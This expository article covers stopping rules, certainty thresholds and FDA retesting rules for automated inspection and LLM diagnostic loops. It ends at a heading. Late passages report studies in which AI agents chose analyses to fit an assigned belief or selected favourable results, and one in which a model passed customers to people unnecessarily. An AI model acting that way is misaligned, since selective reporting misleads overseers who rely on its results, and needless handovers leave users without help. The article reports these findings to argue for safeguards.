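ACTMED, a system that recommends medical tests one at a time, has a futility rule based on the expected change in its diagnosis. Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, built it around a language model. Each round has four steps:

1. The model estimates the probability p that the patient has a certain disease.
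2. For each test that remains, it generates ten plausible results and estimates a new probability q for each.
3. The system measures the change from p to q for each result and averages the changes for each test.
4. It picks the test with the largest average change, and recommends it only if that average reaches a minimum.

The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

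The minimum is the divergence that would result from moving p part of the way to 50 percent, where the diagnosis would flip. A setting called γ determines how far. If p is 80 percent and γ is 0.5, the target is halfway, at 65 percent, and the minimum is KL(0.65‖0.80), or about 0.061. (The printed formula measures γ from the 50 percent end. This gives the same target for γ = 0.5, but it would make higher values of γ more lenient, contrary to the description and the results.)

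In a published hepatitis C example, the best test in the first round was the liver enzyme AST, with an expected change of 0.316. Once its result was known, the best remaining test had an expected change of only 0.028. If the patient's probability had been 80 percent both times, the system would have ordered AST and then stopped.

In the experiments, each patient could have at most three tests. With the smaller of two GPT-4o models, raising γ from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the average number of tests for hepatitis from 2.36 to 1.48. However, the evaluation covered only about 1,000 patients. A decision to stop also does not mean the diagnosis is reliable. On the diabetes data, the smaller model was right only 59 percent of the time.

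The rule is also weak in the cases where more testing is most likely to be fruitless. A patient at 50 percent is already at the flipping point, so the minimum is zero and any test qualifies. The rule ends testing when the diagnosis already looks clear, but a patient who stays near 50 percent will go on to the limit of three tests.

### What another reading is worth

A large change in probability is useless if it doesn't change the decision. A value-of-information rule therefore compares the cost of a reading with the money it would save by improving the decision.

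Suppose a tablet batch has a 10 percent chance of being bad. Accepting a bad batch costs €100,000 and rejecting a good one costs €20,000. The expected loss is €10,000 from accepting now and €18,000 from rejecting, so the plant should accept. A laboratory test costs €500, detects 80 percent of bad batches and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of good ones.

- An alarm has a probability of 17 percent and raises the probability of a bad batch to 47 percent. The plant should then reject, with an expected loss of about €10,600.
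- No alarm has a probability of 83 percent and lowers the probability of a bad batch to 2.4 percent. The plant should then accept, with an expected loss of about €2,400.

The average loss with the test is 0.17 × €10,600 + 0.83 × €2,400, or about €3,800. The test saves €6,200, so it is well worth its price.

Now suppose the batch is bad with probability 1 percent. An alarm would raise this to 7.5 percent, but accepting would still have a lower expected loss than rejecting. The test cannot change the decision, so its value is zero.

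This calculation covers only the next reading, which can be a mistake. Two independent alarms would raise the probability from 1 to 39 percent, enough to justify rejection. If each test cost €300 and the plant ran the second test only after an alarm, testing would cost €332 on average and save €442. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) avoids the problem by working backwards from the last permitted round. At each earlier round, the system compares the cost of handing over with the cost of one more reading plus the expected cost of acting optimally from then on.

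When a person can take over a case, another reading may no longer be worth its cost. Suppose a person can correctly settle the case of the batch with a 10 percent risk for €3,000, which makes handing over now the cheapest choice. If the plant ran the laboratory test first, it would hand over after an alarm and accept the batch otherwise, for an average loss of 0.17 × €3,000 + 0.83 × €2,400, or about €2,510. The test would therefore save €490 compared with handing over immediately, slightly less than it costs.

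No test can be worth more than perfect knowledge. In the original example, perfect knowledge would save €10,000, so a test that costs more than that cannot be worthwhile. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, use this limit in a shortcut for patent searches. They multiply the value of perfect knowledge by the probability that the next document reveals an earlier invention, and continue only if the product exceeds the cost of reading that document.

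In their tests, the shortcut generally did better than rules that aim to find a fixed share of the relevant documents, but it can stop too early. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an earlier invention exists, a 20 percent chance that the next document would reveal it if it does, and missing it would cost €100,000. Reading the document would save 0.1 × 0.2 × €100,000 = €2,000 on average. The shortcut counts the 10 percent twice, so it gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × €100,000 = €200.

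Language models can estimate the necessary probabilities themselves. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had models simulate a user's likely replies and ask a question only if the expected benefit outweighed the burden of asking, up to a fixed number of questions. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 comparisons. Unlike a confidence threshold, it takes the stakes into account. In one experiment, a correct medical diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal game, so the same doubt justified more questions for the diagnosis.

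### Choosing a rule

| Rule | What the plant needs to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collection limit | A maximum number of readings, or a budget | Spends too much on hopeless cases and cuts off promising ones |
| Futility rule | How much further readings are likely to change the result | Stops too early if it looks only one reading ahead, or continues because of noise in the estimates |
| Value of information | The same, plus the cost of each error, of a reading and of a handover | Gives wrong answers if the costs or probabilities are wrong |

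A plant can combine the rules, as Dong and colleagues do, but it should always include the collection limit because that limit still works when the estimates behind the other rules are wrong. For example, if a camera system is set up to treat repeated photographs as independent, it will overestimate how much the next one can add and may keep taking them.

The same mistake can also end the search too soon. If glare makes a cracked tablet look sound in every photograph, the calculated probability that it is sound soon approaches 100%. Under a value-of-information rule, another reading then has no benefit, so the system stops before reaching the collection limit. To catch such errors, the plant could send a random sample of the accepted tablets for a different kind of inspection.

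## Setting the certainty level

A plant can calculate a suitable certainty level from two costs, but it also needs enough test cases to show that the system is as reliable as the level requires.

### A level from two costs

Suppose a person can examine a doubtful tablet for €20 and always judges it correctly, while a wrong automatic decision costs €10,000 on average. If the system's answer is right with probability q, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × €10,000. With r for the cost of a review and e for the cost of an error, the automatic decision is cheaper when

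(1 − q)·e < r, which means q > 1 − r/e

If a review costs €20 and a wrong action costs €10,000, the certainty threshold is 1 − 20/10,000 = 0.998. At a certainty of 0.99, acting automatically would cost €100 on average, five times as much as the review. At 0.999, it would cost €10, half as much as the review.

*Removable Defects* (2026) credits this rule to Chow's work of 1957 and 1970, and stresses that the threshold must change with the costs involved. If an error cost €100,000, the level would rise to 0.9998. A level of 0.95 is right only if an error costs 20 times as much as a review.

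### Reviewers who make mistakes

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, adds the reviewer's mistakes to the formula. If a share h of cases is still wrong after review, each review has an expected cost of r + h·e, and the level becomes

1 − h − r/e

If reviewers misjudge 1 percent of doubtful tablets, the certainty level falls from 0.998 to 0.988, and at 5 percent it falls to 0.948. Less reliable reviewers therefore justify more automatic decisions. If the formula gives zero or less, review is never worth its cost. The plant has to measure the reviewers' error rate, h, on the cases that reach them, because people may make more mistakes on doubtful tablets than on ordinary ones.

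*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) simulated reviewers who are sometimes wrong, using a classifier that predicts when the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. The simulation set the cost of a review at 1 unit, a false alarm at 3 and a missed warm day at 100. The system sent 44 percent of days to a reviewer. The classifier was right on about 93 percent of those days, so reviewers had to beat that figure to improve accuracy. Reviewers who were right 95 percent of the time raised overall accuracy from 92.7 to 93.6 percent, while reviewers who were right 90 percent of the time lowered it to 91.3 percent.

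When reviewers were right only 70 percent of the time, the average cost was 1.99 units per day. Accounting for their error rate cut this to 1.56, but a fully automatic system with a cut-off adjusted for the unequal costs averaged 0.60.

### Different levels for different answers

The river example needs two certainty levels because wrongly declaring a day cool is much worse than wrongly declaring one warm. With a perfect reviewer, the system should be 99 percent certain before it declares a day cool (1 − 1/100), but only 67 percent certain before it declares one warm (1 − 1/3).

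In the earlier tablet plant example, accepting a bad batch costs €100,000, rejecting a good one costs €20,000, and having a person settle the case costs €3,000. The system should therefore accept a batch when it is at least 97 percent certain that the batch is good, and reject it when it is at least 85 percent certain that the batch is bad.

Now suppose the people who settle these cases are wrong 5 percent of the time. If p is the probability that the batch is bad, handing it over has an expected cost of

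€3,000 + 0.05 × (p × €100,000 + (1 − p) × €20,000)

Comparing this with the cost of accepting, p × €100,000, gives a new acceptance level of 95.8 percent. Comparing it with the cost of rejecting, (1 − p) × €20,000, gives a rejection level of 66.7 percent. The rejection level falls much further because, when a batch is probably bad, a reviewer's mistake is likely to be releasing it, which is the more expensive error.

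In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) study this arrangement of two thresholds with human review between them. In their simulations, extra review brings diminishing returns, and in some regions very little benefit.

Certainty levels may also have to differ because a score of 0.95 does not mean the same thing for every kind of answer. A developer can either recalibrate the scores and use one cut-off, or set a separate cut-off for each group of answers. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compared these options using a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Answering everything gave a penalty of 0.306 per item. Each option reduced the penalty by up to 0.028 per item compared with a single cut-off on the original scores, so the choice depends mostly on whether the developer would rather maintain one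 cut-off or a table of them.

Calibration matters most near the certainty level, where it is also hardest to achieve. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the classifier's risk of error. It ranked days by risk slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but it led to a higher cost, 0.567 units per day compared with 0.416 for the confidence rule. For days that the classifier called cool, the model had to distinguish risks just above 1 percent from risks just below it, and it had learned from only 1,195 days, with classifier errors on about 98 of them.

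### How many test cases a level needs

If a system makes no errors in n independent test cases, its true error rate may still be above zero. The usual 95 percent upper bound, U, is the error rate at which an error-free test would have a probability of only 5 percent:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, U is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An error-free test of 300 cases therefore shows only that the error rate is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.2 percent, to match a level of 0.998, takes about 1,500 error-free cases. Lonkar calculates that a bound of 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

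Each error in the test increases the number of cases required:

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.2% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 3,100 |
| 3 | 3,900 |

The plant has to choose the number of test cases in advance, because adding cases after each error would mean checking the results repeatedly without a statistical correction.

A system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true error rate of 0.1 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 1,500 cases without an error. A test of about 9,100 cases that allows up to 11 errors would raise its chance of passing to 79 percent.

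Only cases that the system decides by itself count towards these totals. If it hands a quarter of cases to people, the plant needs 2,000 test cases to obtain 1,500 automatic decisions. The cases must also be independent. Lonkar warns against counting pages from one bank statement or invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials.

A test can succeed even if the level is wrong, because the test measures an average and the cost formula applies to each case. Suppose 90 percent of the automatic decisions have a 0.05 percent risk of error and the other 10 percent, just above the level, have a 1 percent risk. The average is 0.145 percent, which is below 0.2 percent. But each decision in the riskier group has an expected cost of €100, while a perfect reviewer would have cost €20. The plant should therefore check the cases just above the level separately, although it will rarely have 1,500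 of them.

An average can also hide a dangerous type of error. Lonkar proves that, whatever weights a company chooses, one system can get a better weighted average score than another while doing worse on the most critical measure. Lonkar proposes setting a separate limit for each critical type of error before anyone sees the test results. In the tablet plant, tablets of the wrong product would need their own limit. To show that the camera accepts fewer than 0.2 percent of them, the plant would have to put 1,500 of them on the line and catch every one.

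### A ceiling on errors and a floor on coverage

Selective error is the error rate among the cases the system decides without a person. If selective error is the only limit, the system can easily meet it by handing over everything except the most obvious cases. In Doku's hospital test, accuracy reached 98.6 percent only when the system decided fewer than 1 percent of the stays.

An AI system can fail by handing over cases unnecessarily. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, tested a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, on simulated customer support for mobile phones. Alone, it solved 29 percent of the tasks, and it mostly failed by passing customers to a person while it still had checks to try. When a separate controller made the routine decisions, the same model solved 96 percent. A limit on selective error would not have revealed this fault, because a handover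 does not count as an error.

Setting only a minimum coverage doesn't work either, because the system can meet it by guessing. Coverage and selective error usually rise and fall together. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes MoBayes, a diagnostic system that asks a minimum number of questions, gives a diagnosis once the leading disease reaches a threshold, and abstains if none has done so by the maximum number. A clinic can lower the threshold to handle many patients quickly or raise it to make fewer mistakes on those it diagnoses. A plant therefore needs to set both a maximum selective error and a minimum coverage. The minimum coverage also limits how many cases reviewers receive.

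*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds a measure of the system's usefulness as a third requirement and covers all three with one guarantee. *READY or Not* (2026) includes the human reviewers in the test and looks for the cheapest arrangement that makes the whole process reliable enough. Including reviewers matters because selective error doesn't count mistakes made after a handover. If the system decides 80 percent of cases with a 1 percent error rate, and reviewers get 5 percent of the rest wrong, the overall error rate is 1.8 percent.

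For some systems, no certainty level meets both limits. Lonkar concludes that such a system does not qualify for automatic decisions, and that the company must not relax the threshold after seeing the errors.

### Choosing among several levels

Plant staff will usually want to try several certainty levels and keep the one with the highest coverage. But if they test them all on the same cases, each extra level adds another chance that one will pass by luck.

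*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this by testing, for each candidate level, the hypothesis that its error rate is above the limit. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the limit, so a small p-value is evidence that the level is safe.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the allowed 5 percent by the number of candidates. Fixed-sequence testing often does better. The plant chooses an order in advance, normally from the strictest level to the loosest, tests each at the full 5 percent and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve an unsafe level only if it passes the first unsafe one in the sequence, which has a probability of at most 5 percent.

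Here is an invented test with 1,000 cases and an error limit of 1 percent:

| Level | Cases decided | Errors | p-value | Result in a fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 600 | 1 | 0.017 | Passes |
| 0.995 | 800 | 3 | 0.042 | Passes |
| 0.99 | 900 | 6 | 0.21 | Fails, so testing stops |
| 0.98 | 950 | 9 | n/a | Not tested |

The plant can set the certainty level at 0.995 and decide 80 percent of cases automatically. With the Bonferroni correction, each of the four levels would have needed a p-value of 0.0125 or less, and none would have passed. Both methods remain valid for scores with inversion zones, because neither requires errors to become rarer as the level rises.

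### Dividing an error budget across rounds

A data-gathering loop checks its score after every round, so some methods divide the total risk among the rounds. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) splits the allowed probability of a calibration failure equally across rounds and settings. With one setting and five rounds, a 5 percent allowance gives each round 1 percent.

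An equal split may waste part of the allowance on rounds that need little of it. In *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead use a separate set of questions to search for a good split. Their language models look up information for up to three rounds, with a different threshold for each round and a "Can't Answer" option at the end. On one set of questions, Qwen3.5-9B needed an average of 1.8 rounds instead of three. On another, GPT-4o-mini always used all three, so the method saved no rounds.

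Zhou and colleagues' guarantee applies to a list of possible answers. With the chosen probability, the list contains the right answer if the model produced it at any point, and "Can't Answer" if it did not. On a third set of questions, Qwen's lists averaged 43 entries. Such a list might help a person, but a plant can't release a batch based on 43 possible answers.

### Testing the whole stop rule

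Another approach is to test the stop rule as a single unit, however many rounds it contains. *Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) does this for a language model that diagnoses abdominal pain. Its method, CROS, leaves the choice of medical tests to the model and controls only when to stop.

At each stage the model proposes a diagnosis and the next test, and a separately trained estimator computes the risk that the diagnosis is wrong. A stopping policy consists of a risk threshold τ and a last stage h:

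- If the risk is at or below τ, the system stops and gives the diagnosis.
- If the risk is above τ and the system has not reached stage h, it continues with the proposed test.
- If the risk is still above τ at stage h, the system defers, which means that it hands the patient over.

One of the policies had a threshold of 0.33 and a limit of three tests. The main version, CROS-Mix, randomly picks one of three such policies for each patient, with probabilities that Wu and Rus set to minimise the expected cost. A mixture can come closer than any single policy to a desired balance of errors, coverage and cost.

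The researchers required a selective error of at most 25 percent and a coverage of at least 70 percent. They used an exact binomial test for each limit:

- The error test gives the probability of making so few errors if the true selective error were 25 percent.
- The coverage test gives the probability of deciding so many cases if the true coverage were 70 percent.

In a group of 367 patients, CROS-Mix gave 280 diagnoses, 51 of them wrong. The p-value for errors adds up the probabilities of 0 to 51 errors in 280 diagnoses:

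p = Σ C(280, k) · 0.25ᵏ · 0.75²⁸⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 0 to 51, which is about 0.0043

Here C(280, k) is the number of ways to choose which k diagnoses are wrong. At a 25 percent error rate, we would expect 70 errors, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 51 is unusually few. If coverage were at the 70 percent limit, we would expect about 257 diagnoses, and the probability of 280 or more would be about 0.0044.

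The combined p-value is the larger of the two, 0.0044, which is well below 0.05. Each test can use the full 5 percent, because a policy that breaks either the error limit or the coverage limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that limit, whatever happens in the other test.

These probabilities are valid only if the researchers freeze everything before they see the correct diagnoses for the test group. That includes the risk estimator, the thresholds, the order of testing and the random choice among policies. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies the same principle to a system that checks mathematical answers. It chooses a threshold on development data and tests it on separate data, and its guarantee covers the complete frozen system. If a company later changes any part, it needs to test the system again.

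### Results from emergency patients

Wu and Rus used the records of 1,834 emergency patients with nine possible diagnoses. They developed the system on 1,100 patients, used 367 for the tests above and compared stop rules on the remaining 367:

| Stop rule | Coverage | Selective error | Tests per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own stopping | 100% | 30.8% | 1.53 |
| The model's own stopping, with low-confidence cases handed over | 77.4% | 23.2% | 1.53 |
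| Confidence threshold | 79.6% | 25.7% | 3.64 |
| CROS-Mix | 78.8% | 16.9% | 0.68 |

Better stopping explains only part of the drop in error from 30.8 to 16.9 percent, because CROS-Mix also passed about a fifth of the patients to someone else. When the model decided for itself when to stop and handed over low-confidence cases, the error fell to 23.2 percent. At nearly the same coverage, CROS-Mix lowered it by another 6.3 percentage points and ordered fewer than half as many tests.

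The cost comparison also depends on the cost of a handover, which the researchers set at 10 units, slightly less than the 12 they assigned to a CT scan. At that cost, CROS-Mix averaged 5.57 units per patient, compared with 8.14 for the model's own stopping. If a handover cost more than about 22 units, the model's own stopping would be cheaper, although it would still make far more mistakes.

More data often made the model worse. When the researchers forced it to continue, its error rate was 28.3 percent from the initial history alone, 27.5 percent after one test and 34.3 percent after all 12. However, at every stage, between 62 and 79 percent of the requested tests had no result in the records, so the extra rounds often added a blank entry. The experiment shows that a loop can lose accuracy by continuing, not that medical tests are harmful. The last permitted stage is therefore an important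 part of the rule.

The p-values are exploratory, and Wu and Rus do not present these results as proof of safety, because they had already seen the correct diagnoses for both groups of 367 during earlier work. A real certificate would require patients whose diagnoses nobody on the project had seen. The result was also fragile. When they divided part of the development data in 20 different ways and rebuilt the policies each time, CROS-Mix met the criterion in only six. In five of the 20, no mixture satisfied the stricter limits they used for design. A simpler version with a single policy passed in 15.

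The test was also far too small to confirm the certainty levels that a medicine maker might need. Even if all 280 diagnoses had been right, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the error rate at about 1.1 percent, more than five times the 0.2 percent in the tablet example.

The limits apply only to the average over all patients. In the comparison group, CROS-Mix was wrong on three of the 85 patients with appendicitis whom it diagnosed, but on nine of the 18 with diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. It was wrong on all ten whose records gave nonspecific abdominal pain as the diagnosis. Setting a separate limit for each disease would require many more patients. Even if CROS-Mix had diagnosed all 18 patients with diverticulitis correctly, that would show only that its error rate for the disease was below about 15 percent.

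## Results outside specification and the limit on retesting

A measurement is out of specification when it falls outside the acceptance limits for the product. For example, if tablets must contain between 90 and 110 percent of the labelled amount of drug, a laboratory result of 80 percent is out of specification. Such a result is evidence against the item, whereas an undecided case lacks enough evidence either way.

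A result can be both out of specification and uncertain. If the laboratory measures 89.8 percent with a possible error of half a percentage point, the true content may be within the limits, but the manufacturer still has to investigate.

A system that tests in a loop can easily treat a failing result as an unclear one. For example, it might keep testing a batch until it is 95 percent certain that the batch is good. A failing result lowers that certainty, so the system runs another test, as it would after a blurred photograph. If it has no rule for rejection, it can only accept the batch or run out of tests.

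Suppose a bad batch has a 30 percent chance of passing each test, and the results are independent. Its chance of passing at least once in n tests is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 51 percent for two tests, 83 percent for five and 97 percent for ten. A pass after several failures does little to show that the batch is good. If a good batch passes each test 95 percent of the time, four failures followed by a pass are about 12,000 times as probable with a bad batch as with a good one, but a system that considers only the latest result would accept the batch.

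### How a laboratory should investigate a failure

Long before AI, laboratories were tempted to repeat a test until it passed. FDA inspectors found firms that did this and then disregarded the failures, which the agency calls "testing into compliance". FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) recommends a two-phase investigation instead.

The first phase takes place in the laboratory. The analyst keeps any stable prepared solutions so the laboratory can test possible explanations on the same material. A supervisor then goes through the method with the analyst and checks the raw data, the calculations, the instrument and the reference standards. If they suspect a brief instrument fault, they can inject the same solution again.

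Clear evidence of a laboratory error invalidates an out-of-specification result, and a retest replaces it. Someone must have observed and documented an event that can reasonably explain the failure, so a suspicion is not enough.

If the laboratory finds no clear error, the second phase begins. The quality unit, which approves or rejects products, reviews the production records and checks whether the problem has occurred before. It also considers other batches, including those already on sale. Even if it rejects the batch, the unit must still investigate, because the same fault may have affected the others.

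The second phase may include two kinds of further testing:

- **Retesting** uses another portion of the original sample. It can reveal a faulty instrument or a dilution error, and a second analyst often does it.
- **Resampling** uses other units from the batch. It is appropriate when the original sample may not represent the batch, for example because someone prepared it badly.

The firm should set a maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and should not change it in response to the results. FDA does not prescribe a number, since some methods vary more than others. The procedure should also set a point at which testing ends and the firm evaluates the batch. If the results are unsatisfactory then, the firm must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. After rejecting the batch, it may run any number of tests to find the cause.

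The firm keeps every result, even an invalid one. The investigation can end in three ways:

| Finding | The failing result | The batch |
|---|---|---|
| A documented laboratory error | No longer counts, but stays in the records | The firm judges it on the valid results |
| A confirmed failure | Counts | The firm should reject it |
| No cause found, and no confirmation | Counts in full | The quality unit decides, erring on the side of caution |

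### Three sets of results

FDA illustrates these rules with laboratory tests whose acceptable range is 90 to 110 percent.

In the first example, the laboratory measures 89 percent, then 90 and 91 on retesting. The average is exactly 90, which is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm the failure because they are so close to 89 that all three results could come from the same slightly weak product. A 95 percent interval around the average runs from about 87.5 to 92.5, so the data do not show which side of the limit the true value is on.

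In the second example, the results are 80, 85 and 105. The average is again 90, but the interval runs from about 57 to 123. These results do not confirm the first one, and they vary so much that the measurements may be unreliable. In both examples, the quality unit should look at the individual results, not the average.

The third example begins with 89.5, followed by seven retests: 99.0, 98.9, 99.0, 99.1, 98.8, 99.1 and 99.0. The retests differ so little that the first result is almost 90 standard deviations below their average. Variation of the size seen in the retests cannot explain this gap, so something different must have happened in the first test.

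An outlier test would flag the 89.5, but FDA does not allow a laboratory to invalidate a chemical result this way, because the test cannot identify the cause. The quality unit may still release this batch, only because a full investigation supports the retests. The laboratory found no error, the production records showed nothing unusual, the process had a good history, and other tests of the batch agreed with the seven passing results. The firm should also follow up on whatever the laboratory failed to detect.

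The other tests matter because all seven retests came from the original sample, which may not have represented the batch.

### The Barr ruling

An important precedent for these rules is *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, an opinion that Judge Alfred Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey issued in February 1993. The government wanted the court to stop the drug maker Barr from selling some of its products and to make it recall others. The government argued that a batch fails whenever a single result is out of specification, unless the firm can invalidate that result. Barr said that a batch fails only when further testing confirms the result.

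Wolin took a position between the two. He considered it extreme to fail a batch because of one bad tablet in a million, and he accepted that a laboratory cannot always find the cause of an error. But he required firms to investigate every failing result and to state in their procedures, in advance, when testing would end. If a batch's results were still unsatisfactory at that point, the firm had to reject it.

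Barr's procedure did not meet this standard. If a chemical test failed and the laboratory found no error, two other analysts retested the same sample. Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of the three results was within the limits. Results of 89, 91 and 91, for example, would have been enough for release. The US District Court for the District of New Jersey rejected this rule, although Barr pointed out that other firms used it. The court added, relying on an FDA inspector's testimony, that three passes out of four or five out of six would not overcome an unexplained failure, but that seven out of eight possibly would.

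A calculation shows why those numbers are reasonable. Suppose again that a good batch passes each test 95 percent of the time and a bad one 30 percent of the time. A failure is then 0.70/0.05 = 14 times as probable with a bad batch, while a pass is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, times as probable with a good one. Two passes together favour a good batch by about 10 to 1, but one failure favours a bad batch by 14 to 1, so two passes out of three still point slightly towards a bad batch. Three out of four favour a good batch by 2.3 to 1, five out of six by 23 to 1 and seven out of eight by 228 to 1.

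The table compares four retest rules under the same assumptions:

| Rule | Bad batches accepted | Good batches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One test, no retests | 30% | 95% |
| Up to five tests, accept at the first pass | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| After a failure, two retests must both pass | 36% | 99.5% |
| After a failure, seven retests must all pass | 30% | 98.5% |

The rule with seven retests passes 70 percent of the good batches that failed by chance, and almost no bad ones. It cannot catch the 30 percent of bad batches that pass the first test. Catching those would require a better test. The table's figures also assume that the results are independent, so they overstate how convincing retests of one sample would be.

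The court ordered Barr to recall 12 of the 15 batches that the government had listed. Barr had released eight of them because new samples passed after both the first test and the retests had failed. In another, a batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets contained only 64.8 percent of the stated codeine, below the 75 percent minimum. Barr tested 50 more tablets, found them all acceptable and released the batch.

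That test is meant to detect differences between tablets. If mixing was uneven, most tablets could be fine and a few much too weak, so the fifty passing tablets did not contradict the failing one.

One of the three batches that did not have to be recalled was of propylthiouracil, a thyroid medicine. Barr had documented the analyst errors it suspected, repeated the tests with the correct standards and obtained passing results.

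### Testing into compliance today

The practice still occurs. *ABS Corporation* (2026), a July 2026 warning letter from FDA to a maker of animal drugs in Nebraska, describes a batch that failed with a result of 4.03. The company tested three more bottles and got 4.49, 4.51 and 4.40, the last of which also failed. It then combined the three new results and released the batch. FDA blacked out the method of combining them in the public letter, but *FDA Warning Letter* (2026), a trade account, gives the missing word as "averaged", which fits the company's promise to stop accepting averaged results.

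The three retests average 4.47. Including the original failure would have lowered the average to 4.36, below the result of the bottle that failed at 4.40. The company also knew that production staff had caused the failure by skipping an adjustment that the batch instructions required, so it was not a laboratory error.

For another product, 17 samples exceeded the upper limit. Someone crossed out the limit by hand and wrote in a higher one without justification. Lowering the required certainty level after a batch has failed to reach it would be the same mistake.

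Other companies received similar warnings. *FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls, inadequate investigations* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Spa De Soleil resampled and retested products to try to get passing microbiological results. RAPS's *FDA cites firms for CGMP violations, failure to submit PMA application* reports that Active Cosmetics Manufacturing released batches after they passed retests, without thoroughly investigating the original failures.

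### The same rules in an automatic loop

A plant must define where one test ends and the next begins before it can apply these rules to a loop. Laboratories already do this. A method may require two or three injections of the same solution and report their average, which FDA treats as one test with one result. The method must fix the number of injections and limit how much they may differ. If they stay within that limit, one low injection does not make the result fail.

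In the tablet plant, a whole run of Wald's test counts as one test. The plan allows for some defects, so a defective tablet is not a failed test, and drawing the next tablet continues the same run. Starting a new run after a rejection is a retest.

Each run of Wald's test accepts about 1 percent of bad batches. If an operator could restart the system after every rejection, five runs would accept about 5 percent of them, and unlimited runs would accept them all. The software should therefore store results under the batch number, so that a restart, a power cut or a new shift cannot erase a rejection.

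**A failure should not be averaged away.** Suppose the camera photographs a tablet from five angles, and a crack is visible from only one of them. The model's probability that the tablet is sound is 0.05 for that photograph and 0.99 for each of the other four. The average is 0.80, and five more photographs from the other angles would raise it to about 0.90. But photographs that cannot show the crack are not evidence that it is absent, so the passing results do not contradict the failing one, as with the aspirin and codeine tablets.

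The plant may discard a photograph only if it finds a cause, such as glare, and it has to look for that cause in passing photographs too. Suppose a cracked tablet passes in 20 percent of photographs, and 30 percent of all photographs have glare that does not affect the result. If the system checks only failing photographs for glare and allows one retake, the chance of passing rises to about 25 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2). Checking passing photographs in the same way would keep it at 20 percent. The system can avoid this problem by checking image quality before the model classes the tablet, as described earlier. Similarly, FDA tells analysts who notice an obvious error to document it immediately, instead of finishing the test to see what result they get.

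If the system finds no documented cause for a failure, a person should decide whether it was a fluke. In the laboratory, that decision belongs to the quality unit, which can use production records and other evidence that the camera cannot provide.

A second AI model is a poor substitute for the second analyst. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each marked as correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

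The person also needs the complete record, particularly if an AI agent prepares the investigation report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) studied AI agents that analysed data after researchers assigned them a belief. The agents tended to choose final analyses that agreed with that belief, and many of their reports passed a review of the methods. A reviewer who sees only the final report can therefore miss that an agent selected its analysis to fit a belief.

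A company also cannot rely on an agent to report results impartially. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) tested leading agents and found that they refused to select favourable results in one setting but selected them in up to 100 percent of their analyses in another. The software around the agent should save every run automatically, so that the agent cannot choose which runs to keep.

### Trying again with a new output

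When a program written by a language model fails a check, the model can write another. This is closer to making a new batch than to retesting an old one, because the new program may be better. But each new attempt also raises the chance that a wrong program will eventually pass.

Iyengar gives a formula for the result. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, τ the probability that the check accepts a correct attempt and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted is a = τp, and the probability that the check accepts it at all is s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system submits one of the accepted attempts at random, the probability that it submits a correct answer after N attempts is

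S = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

As N grows, S approaches a/s but never exceeds it. Suppose the model is right 20 percent of the time, and the check accepts 95 percent of correct programs and 10 percent of wrong ones. Then a = 0.19, s = 0.27 and the ceiling is about 70 percent:

| Attempts | Correct program submitted | Wrong program submitted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 8% | 73% |
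| 5 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| 20 | 70% | 30% | 0.2% |

If the model cannot solve the task at all, further attempts only raise the chance of submitting a wrong program, from 10 percent after one attempt to 41 percent after five and 88 percent after 20. Retesting a bad batch carries the same kind of risk, because any passing result would be wrong.

A pass that comes after many attempts deserves extra suspicion, because tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write up to 200 programs for each task. They checked the programs with a small set of tests and used a much larger hidden set to find out which were really correct. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best limit on attempts was often below ten once wrong programs were penalized. For some weak models, it was zero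 when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a correct one.

### Where the comparison with the laboratory weakens

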